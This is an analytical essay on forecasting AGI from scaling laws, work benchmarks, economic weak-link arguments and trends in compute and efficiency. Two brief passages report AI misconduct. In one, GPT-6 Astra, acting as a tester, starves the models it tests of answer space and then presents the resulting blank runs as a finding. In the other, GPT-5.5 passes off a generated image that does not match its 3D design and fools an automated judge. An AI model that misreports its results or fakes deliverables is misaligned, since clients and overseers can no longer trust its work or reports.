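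Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis. It fits the Chinchilla data reasonably well, since the published data exponent of 0.28 and the refitted 0.37 are both fairly close to 1/3. But it describes the average loss in pretraining, and results on individual tests look less uniform. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports that the data exponent on HumanEval, a programming test, was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture of text and 0.18 for models trained on a version without code, so ten times the data removes 65% of the reducible error with code in the mixture and 34% without it. Both findings could be right if exponents are nearly universal on text like the training data and vary on everything else.

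### From one loss to another

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift more directly by plotting a model's loss on one kind of text against its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models at different points in training. The losses followed a shifted power law:

L_y − E_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

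L_x is the loss on general text, and L_y is the loss on only the correct answers to a test. E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The law held even on tests where a model never did better than guessing, so it may be useful for tasks that AI can't yet do.

It also gives the exponents needed in the formula for error in use. If the reducible loss on general text falls as C^(−α), the reducible loss on the test falls as C^(−ακ). Under the Chinchilla law, halving the reducible loss on general text takes about 90 times the compute. If κ were 0.5 for some task, halving the reducible loss there would take about 8,000 times the compute.

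Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the model size, the length of text the model could process or the optimizer settings made almost no difference, and the same was true of replacing the usual transformer design with Mamba, a very different kind of network. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. The table compares three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different dataset.

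| Training data | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU (exam questions) | Loss on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Loss on PIQA (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on text, but the FineWeb-Edu model is far better on the exam questions in MMLU, while the C4 model is slightly better on the two everyday tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. The Pile model has the lowest average loss on text but the highest loss on both everyday tests. These are single runs of small models, and the MMLU values are noisy (a slightly smaller model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.52), but the pattern is clear enough to be a problem for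 forecasters who use average loss to predict performance on specific tasks.

A curve that predicts performance in use from general loss is valid only for a particular mix of training data. Developers change their mix with almost every model, partly to improve on tasks their customers care about. A forecaster who fits the curve to past models therefore assumes that future models will be trained on similar data.

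### Carrying a law to a new domain

For many kinds of work, nobody has trained enough models to fit a scaling curve. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) try to predict the curve for a new domain from one that researchers have already measured. They treat the new domain as a transformed version of the old one and use ρ to measure the fraction of the information about the correct answer that survives the transformation.

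If the transformation is reversible, such as a change in how software encodes the text, then ρ is 1 and the exponents and the floor stay the same. If it destroys information, the predicted loss is

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β)·ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

The lost information makes the data less useful, which increases the second term, and it raises the floor, which no amount of data can undo. The constants ν, κ and μ describe the type of transformation, and researchers fit them in the original domain. (This κ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.)

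Han and colleagues tested the method on hospital data. In one task, models predicted whether patients would die in hospital from measurements such as vital signs, with varying amounts of added noise. In the other, they used a scaling law fitted to web text to predict how language models would scale on hospital discharge summaries. They estimated ρ by comparing how well a standard compression program shrank the two kinds of text.

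| Shift | ρ | Data exponent, predicted and measured | Error | Floor, predicted and measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 0.75 | 0.296 and 0.284 | 4.2% | 2.78 and 2.65 | 4.9% |
| Moderate noise | 0.50 | 0.251 and 0.244 | 2.9% | 3.78 and 3.78 | under 0.1% |
| Heavy noise | 0.25 | 0.182 and 0.193 | 5.5% | 4.78 and 5.14 | 6.9% |
| Web text to discharge summaries | 0.54 | 0.321 and 0.325 | 1.3% | 4.00 and 4.41 | 9.3% |

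The paper describes the exponents as accurate to within 3%, but only two of the four are. An error of a few percent in the exponent would still be small enough for most forecasts. The floor is a bigger problem, because for discharge summaries it is off by 0.41, more than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss on text like its training data. A target loss close to the floor could look reachable when it isn't.

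As written, the formula changes the size of the data term and the floor but not β, so it isn't clear how it produces predicted exponents that fall from 0.30 to 0.18 as the noise increases.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the new domain is like the old one with some information removed. Discharge summaries roughly qualify, because they use ordinary English with a narrower vocabulary and many stock phrases. The method may fail when the new domain contains information that the old one lacks, or when the lost information is mostly in the details that matter most. It doesn't cover a move from text to images, and the researchers doubt it works for a move from ordinary text to computer code. Much of the work that would count toward AGI involves information that the old domain lacks.

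### Tasks that never appeared in training

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is one way a model can handle tasks missing from its training data. Researchers have studied it most precisely with linear regression, where each task is a hidden rule that turns a list of numbers x into a number y.

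Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on tasks unlike those it trained on. The general version uses matrices that describe how the inputs vary together. With only one input, it reduces to

relative error = (1 − r)^(2L)

Here r is the variance of the inputs in use divided by their variance in training, and L is the number of layers. Always answering zero gives an error of 1. The formula assumes long prompts and complete training on inputs that always have the same variance.

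If r is 1, the error is zero. If r is 1.5, the error is 0.25 with one layer and 0.004 with four, so a deeper model handles a small mismatch better. But if r is 3, the error rises from 4 with one layer to 256 with four, because the added layers repeat a correction that is too large for the new inputs. In this setting, whether scaling up helps depends on the size of the mismatch. Results on the training distribution can't show this, because the error there is zero at any depth.

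Bordelon and colleagues then varied the structure of the inputs from one prompt to the next during training. The model could no longer rely on a single fixed structure, so it learned a more general method. Adding layers now helped, and the loss followed a law similar to Chinchilla's, with separate terms for the network's width and depth.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied the training tasks must be for a standard transformer to generalize beyond them. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained models on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one and tested them on all the others. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well on directions like those in training and badly on the rest. Above 120°, they did about equally well on every direction, including those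 opposite the center of the training region. With noisy data, this change happened at about 135°.

This is an example of success outside the training distribution, but the models learned to handle every task only after training on a region that contained nearly all of them. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a given one, and about 99% lie within 135°. The change was not completely abrupt, since training on directions within 45°, less than 1% of the total, already gave the models some ability beyond 45°.

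Goddard and colleagues also compared their models with an ideal learner that was given the exact set of tasks that could occur in training. This learner performs optimally on those tasks, but its predictions never use a rule from outside the training region. The transformers outperformed it on distant tasks because they had not fitted the training distribution perfectly. So a lower training loss need not mean better performance on new tasks, and could in principle mean worse.

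Variety here means both the number of training tasks and how widely they are spread. Goddard and colleagues varied both in a further 480 models. Models trained on few tasks memorized them. Models trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks of the same sort, but only those trained on many tasks spread over a wide region could solve tasks from outside that region.

### Does combining tasks help?

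The regression experiments are a small example of meta-learning, or training a system to get better at learning new tasks. In the blog post *Scaling Laws*, Jamie suggests meta-learning as a possible route to general ability, along with synergy, where training on two kinds of task helps more than doubling the training on one. Jamie speculates that something like general intelligence might emerge from enough synergy and compute.

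Synergy between kinds of training data does seem to exist. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* finds that a formula predicts the loss on one domain more accurately if it includes every domain's share of the training data, not just that domain's own. The kinds of task in the formula for error in use are therefore not independent, because more training on one can change the curve for another.

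Hamidieh and colleagues tried to measure these effects in 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They divided the training data into eight domains and related the mixture to scores on 11 tests. Combining code with mathematics or science appeared to help more than the sum of their separate effects, while combining mathematics with books appeared to do harm. But developers had chosen the mixtures for their own reasons, so these are only correlations. Including terms for pairs of domains also raised the typical share of variation that the formula explained on held-out models only slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

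To check their formula, the researchers trained small models on the mixtures it predicted would be best and worst for three tests. The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons. On HumanEval with 150 million parameters, the loss per byte was 0.72 with the best mixture and 1.06 with the worst. But a simple equal mixture beat the predicted best on one test at the smaller size, and the predicted worst beat the equal mixture on another test at the larger size. The check used only the separate effect of each domain, so it didn't test synergy between pairs of domains.

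A forecast of AGI depends on whether varied training increases the exponent on tasks outside the training data or only lowers the error at a given scale. Halving the gap takes about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, but about a thousand times with 0.10. Goddard and colleagues measured errors on unseen tasks but not how those errors fall as compute grows, and Hamidieh and colleagues estimated exponents only on tests closely related to the training data.

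### What a theory would have to supply

To turn the formula for error in use into a date, a forecaster would need an exponent, a floor, a coefficient and a weight for each kind of task. For 20 kinds, that makes 79 numbers, because the last weight follows from the others. Researchers can estimate the exponents and floors for tasks on which they have tested many models, as long as the training data stay similar. The weights have to come from studies of how people use AI and what they do at work.

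Predicting the error on a task that no model has seen requires a rule that calculates it from a description of the task and the training data. Bordelon and colleagues have such a rule for linear regression, where a few numbers describe the whole difference between training and use. Han and colleagues have an approximate one for domains that have lost information. Nobody has a measure of the distance between, for example, the text of the internet and running a construction project, or a law that converts that distance into a failure rate.

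Even a small share of unfamiliar tasks can make it impossible to predict a firm date for AGI. Suppose AGI requires an average failure rate of at most 5%, and 10% of the work is unlike anything in the training data. A model that never failed on the other 90% would still need to succeed on at least half of the unfamiliar work. A curve fitted to the familiar tasks cannot predict when a model will reach that level.

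## How uneven is real work, and how does that move the date?

A forecaster who needs realistic weights can start with what people already use AI for. The AI companies have the best data, though each sees only its own customers. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of the use of its Claude models but only 4% of US jobs. Transport, food preparation and construction account for a much smaller share of use than of jobs. About 35% of weekday conversations and nearly half of weekend ones are personal.

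People use ChatGPT for a different mix of tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study done with OpenAI, found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming and more than 70% were unrelated to work. The two companies count use differently, but a forecaster who weighted tasks by Claude usage would still give programming several times more weight than one who relied on ChatGPT usage.

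AI is also still absent from most work. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected about 4%. Todd's own forecast was 12% by 2027. Even at 12%, usage logs would contain nothing about almost nine-tenths of work tasks.

### The tasks people don't bring

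People mostly give AI the tasks they expect it to do well. If kind i makes up a share wᵢ of all work, and people bring a fraction aᵢ of it to AI, then

share of AI use = wᵢaᵢ / Σ wⱼaⱼ

A forecaster can observe the left side but needs wᵢ. Where AI is unreliable, aᵢ is small, so hard tasks almost vanish from the data. The mix also shifts as models improve, which can make the trend misleading. In this made-up example, AI gets better and its measured success rate falls:

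| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks (40% of work) | 90% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks (60% of work) | 20% | 40% |
| Routine tasks given to AI | 100% | 100% |
| Hard tasks given to AI | 10% | 50% |
| Success rate in the usage data | 81% | 69% |
| Success rate on all the work | 48% | 60% |

A survey that Anthropic linked to usage records shows some of this selection. Managers were 23% of the roughly 9,700 respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgment and knowledge of the situation. People with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing others.

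Usage data can also miss things that AI does well. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than Claude's logs showed for their occupations, perhaps because few people had tried it on those tasks. In an earlier report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about anonymized transcripts to estimate how complex tasks were and how often Claude succeeded. Those estimates also cover only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude.

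### Tests built from paid work

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the tasks themselves. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did this when they built the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the average project took 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Most projects produce visual or audio work, such as a product animation, an apartment design or a musical arrangement.

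An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with November scores from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

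| Agent or model | Date of score | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Better test conditions explain part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators extended the time limit and installed more software. Most of the later increase therefore probably came from better models and the second agent.

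Manus's completion rate of 2.5% counts every project equally. Weighting projects by price lowers it to 1.2%, because the projects Manus completed were worth about half the average. Scale AI reports that the freelancers earned $143,991 in total, of which Manus would have earned $1,720.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. It draws on 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared AI and human deliverables for 220 of these tasks without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

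By February 2026 the best GDPval score was 74%. Brand and Burnham point out that the best scores that month were 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents, which tests tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. All three benchmarks use realistic paid work, so estimates of how much digital work AI could do that month could have ranged from 4% to 74%, depending on the sample of tasks.

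Even the ranking of models depends on the kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many freelance projects as Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher, 1800 points to 1785, in head-to-head comparisons on another test of knowledge work in Anthropic's table. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an adapted version of GDPval, a gap that means the older model would win about 56% of comparisons.

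### Work that is still hard

GDPval's main weakness is that its instructions contain everything the worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out things like where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses GDPval as its main example of why benchmarks are a poor guide to job automation.

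Epoch AI then tested models on its own staff's work, which required the models to gather context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The researchers count this as failure because every piece of work would have needed revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at learning a style from examples or making judgments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about those models.

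A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard either. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

How long a freelance project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate didn't fall as human working time rose. Models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game in July 2026, though both are quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

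Differences between occupations look smaller when every task is a short written one. Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to rate answers from 41 models and counted those that a manager would accept without edits. Across job families, the success rate ranged from 49.8% in law to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test excluded physical repairs. The researchers included only tasks where a language model could plausibly save time, supplied all the necessary information and asked for answers of at most 700 words. The hardest work in an occupation may be work that such a test has to leave out.

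### Rare situations

Driverless cars beat people on average but still fail in unusual situations. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

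If we weight situations by the miles driven in them, construction closures hardly count, and Waymo's average remains excellent. California in effect used a different rule, under which one kind of serious failure was enough to keep the cars off a whole class of road.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If 270 million miles had passed without a particular failure, the standard statistical estimate would show with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in 90 million miles. Very few occupations have a record that long. An AI system that manages building projects might complete only a few thousand before someone has to decide whether to trust it with unusual ones.

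### Half of work, 90% of it, or all of it

Suppose that forecasters somehow knew when AI would reach human level in every kind of work. They would still have to choose how to combine the dates. In this invented example, work consists of five groups of tasks:

| Task group | Share of work | Reaches human level | Running total | Maximum output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2027 | 40% | 1.7 times |
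| B | 30% | 2028 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| C | 15% | 2030 | 85% | 6.7 times |
| D | 10% | 2034 | 95% | 20 times |
| E | 5% | 2042 | 100% | No limit from human labor |

If AGI means human-level performance on half of work, it arrives in 2028. The date moves to 2034 if the threshold is 90% of work and to 2042 if it is all work. Two forecasters who agree about every row could still publish dates 14 years apart because they chose different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 85% to 86% moves the date from 2030 to 2034. The average of the five dates, weighted by share of work, is early 2029, when AI could do only 70% of the work.

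A definition can also remove groups from the table. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick's definition deliberately excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He adds that it leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. If groups D and E were physical work, removing them would bring the "all" date forward from 2042 to 2030.

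The table doesn't show how tasks combine into jobs, either. If 5% of employees do all of the group E tasks and nothing else, AI could do everyone else's job by 2034. If every job includes a few group E tasks, AI couldn't do any whole job before 2042, even though it could do 95% of all tasks by 2034.

### Jobs whose parts must all succeed

In many jobs, as in chip manufacturing, one failed step can spoil the whole result. If a project has twenty independent steps and an AI system succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it completes the project only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the system would need to cut its failure rate on each step from 5% to about 0.5%. If failures halved every two and a half years, roughly the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured on text tasks up to late 2025, this would take about eight years.

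Real steps aren't independent, and people who make mistakes usually notice some of them. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten errors, never rejects correct work and sends each failed step back until it passes. The model still succeeds on 95% of attempts, but a step that passes the check is correct about 99.5% of the time. This raises the chance of completing the project from 36% to 90%. So whether anyone can check the intermediate results may affect the date as much as the model's ability.

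The economist Michael Kremer described production in this way in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a simple version,

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is the quality of task i, from 0 to 1, and B is the output if every task goes perfectly. Good work on one task is worth more when the other tasks also go well. Suppose a person does the last of twenty steps and AI does the other nineteen. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, raising the person's success rate from 90% to 100% adds 3.8 percentage points to the project's chance of success. If AI gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the same improvement adds 9.8 points. Better AI can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable, as long as AI can't do that work itself.

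Economists use the term "weak links" more broadly for tasks that hold back total output because nothing else can replace them. Suppose each unit of output requires a fixed amount of every task. If AI takes over a share s of working time at no cost, and people move to the rest, output per worker can grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

This gives the last column of the task-group table. AI that could do half of all work would at most double output, and even AI that could do 95% would raise it at most twentyfold. The last few percent of tasks matter far more for economic growth than their share of present work suggests.

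Checking can be a weak link as well. On the GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person. But if a professional reviewed each result and redid the bad ones, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, and with GPT-4o it was slower. By the same formula, a model that never failed would make the process only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still spent 109 minutes checking.

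### Reorganizing the work

The weak-link argument assumes that the list of required tasks stays the same, but companies can often change it. Banks moved one part of the teller's job to cash machines, and customers learned to use them. Waymo likewise kept its cars off freeways and went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, without waiting until the cars could go everywhere.

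AI is already changing how people divide up some tasks. Anthropic found that when people wrote a blog post with Claude's chat and office tools, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating work to agents, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Freelance work may be changing too. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours.

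Reorganizing work could bring large economic effects forward by years, because companies don't need AI to do every task in the old job. It affects the date of AGI less. If AGI is defined by a fixed list of tasks, redesigning the work doesn't help a system meet the definition. If the definition instead follows whatever tasks people currently do, dropping the ones AI does badly would help, but people would also spend more of their time on the tasks of that kind that remain. Todd notes that by late 2026 AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment.

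### Which fields should come first?

AI should reach human level earliest in work where developers can easily check results, training examples are plentiful, and mistakes do little harm before someone catches them. Easy checking allows reinforcement learning during training and lets a system retry failed steps once deployed. The table applies these criteria to six broad kinds of work, ordered roughly from earliest to latest. The order is a judgment and isn't derived from a scaling law.

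| Kind of work | Checking the result | Training data | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Proof checkers and tests | Plentiful | Usually low before release |
| Research summaries, data analysis, routine writing | An expert has to read it | Plentiful | Moderate |
| Design, video and 3D work | A client has to inspect it | Many finished products, fewer working files | Usually low |
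| Legal and medical decisions | May take months or years | Much of it confidential | High |
| Managing people and long projects | Results are slow and have many causes | Few records of the reasoning | High |
| Physical work in changing surroundings | Often visible, but each attempt takes time | Scarce | Damage or injury |

Progress in mathematics and coding fits this order, and so do the poor results on judgment in Epoch AI's test. Design work shows why easy checking matters. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that didn't match its crude 3D design. A judge had to open the design file to discover the mismatch. Developers who trained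 a model on the automated judge's verdicts would partly be rewarding fakes like this.

The ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected fit the criteria less well. Computing and mathematical tasks had a success rate of 55.6%, below the 63.9% for office and administrative support. That may be because the computing tasks took people 20 hours on average, compared with about three for the office tasks. It may also be because the models had to answer in a short text and couldn't run code and fix their mistakes. Law came last, as the criteria would predict, but it had only 600 ratings.

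Physical work could also move up the list. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Simulation makes attempts easy to repeat and errors harmless, though success there may not carry over to a real kitchen or building site. Driving was a poor candidate by the same criteria, since errors can kill, but Waymo's cars now have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. Waymo could collect data over hundreds of millions of miles and choose where its cars would operate. Plumbers and nurses usually can't choose their surroundings, so AI may take longer to replace them, even if it learns the individual tasks just as quickly.

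## How steadily do compute and training methods improve?

Scaling laws have no time axis. A law might imply that AI needs a thousand times more compute to reach some level of performance, but the date depends on how soon a developer can buy that compute or find a way to manage with less. A forecaster therefore needs a second forecast, of the inputs, which depends on budgets, factories and researchers' ideas. It usually takes the form

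growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much performance a developer gets from each operation. It doubles when a new method gives the same result with half the operations.

### Recent growth rates

In the data that Crox used to grade Cotra's forecast, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Dividing by 3.0 to remove the effect of better algorithms implies that raw training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If both figures are right, most of the growth in raw compute came from higher spending, and the rest (a factor of about 1.5 a year) came from cheaper computing.

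*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take under each assumption.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to gain three orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute only | 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 5.4 |
| With threefold efficiency gains | 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 2.9 |
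| With sixfold efficiency gains | 22-fold | 1.33 | 2.2 |

Forecasters also have to specify which year's methods a compute requirement assumes. If AGI would take 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 methods, and efficiency rises sixfold a year, AGI would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2028 methods.

### Estimating efficiency

Researchers estimate efficiency by asking how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. A simple way is to fit a formula to many models at once:

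score = k·log₁₀(C) + g·t + constant

C is training compute and t is the year of release. A tenfold increase in compute adds k points, and a year of better methods adds g points at the same compute. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year. With made-up values of k = 10 and g = 7.8, efficiency grows sixfold a year. If k were actually 13, it would grow fourfold, so a modest error in k has a large effect on the estimate.

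Estimates of progress also depend on how models are scored. Pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which test scores include. But test scores can make progress look too fast, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then matches older models with less training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

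The NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware in the shortest time. The record fell unevenly from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes a year later, roughly a 15-fold gain. Many of the tricks may not work on models thousands of times larger. An April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* uses the contest to separate the contributions of people and AI agents.

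Year-on-year estimates miss some algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep faster chips busy in larger clusters. If a company does a larger training run while using the same percentage of its chips' capacity as last year, an outside observer would record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though last year's software might not have been able to handle the run.

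### Less compute than outsiders thought

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model. It scored 140.5 on AECI, while the seven Claude models from June to November 2026 discussed earlier all scored at least 169.9. Training compute may have grown severalfold while staying below 10²⁶ FLOP, so these facts don't show that better training methods caused the whole improvement. But a forecaster who expected much better models only after much larger training runs would have been wrong.

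If outsiders overestimated the compute used to train newer models, they probably underestimated how fast efficiency improved. Suppose researchers compare two models released three years apart and estimate that efficiency grew sixfold a year. If the newer model used only a fifth of the compute they assumed, the gain over the three years was five times larger, and the annual rate was about tenfold.

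Forecasts based on compute alone therefore omit what Kaplan considers the larger source of progress, and their compute figures may be wrong. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If a shortage of chips slowed the growth of compute, it would probably slow the discovery of better methods too.

### Better data or better models?

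Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where the efficiency gains in pretraining come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public training dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. Because they couldn't compare losses between models trained on different data, they tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

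At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better models raised it 3.7-fold. Separate effects for data and model explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is far below the sixfold that Ho and colleagues estimated, but Patel and Han tested public methods on tiny models and left out reinforcement learning. If both estimates are roughly right, much of the recent progress came from outside pretraining, from methods that companies kept secret, or from methods that work better at scale.

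The largest runs in the study used 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, contains about 9 billion tokens, so a model of that size wouldn't run out of text. The experiment could therefore show the benefit of better text but hardly any of the benefit of more text, which matters greatly to the largest models.

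Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They think better model designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures little of the benefit of a design that prevents these problems. We therefore can't use the 12.0 and 3.7 to work out how the gains divide in a leading model.

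The division still matters for forecasting because the two sources of progress have different limits. Developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so many times. If better data drove most past gains in pretraining, those gains will slow unless developers can make useful synthetic text, a possibility Patel and Han didn't test.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Growth in inputs can also change speed abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This gave the rates mentioned earlier, 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Their chart includes an unreleased internal model, but they didn't use it in the fit.

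The size of the change depends on the method. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. There are so few models after the break that one new model could change the estimate considerably.

One explanation is that research got faster, perhaps with help from AI. In that case the new pace could continue or increase, and forecasters should use the steeper line. But if research sped up across the whole field, there should also be signs of it at other companies and in tests of ability. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. METR researchers hypothesize that one reason for the mismatch is that models also differ in how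 well they use a longer answer, so scores can improve when loss hardly changes.

A second explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI had also accumulated far more compute than its earlier models had used. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which was long enough for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that these take three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

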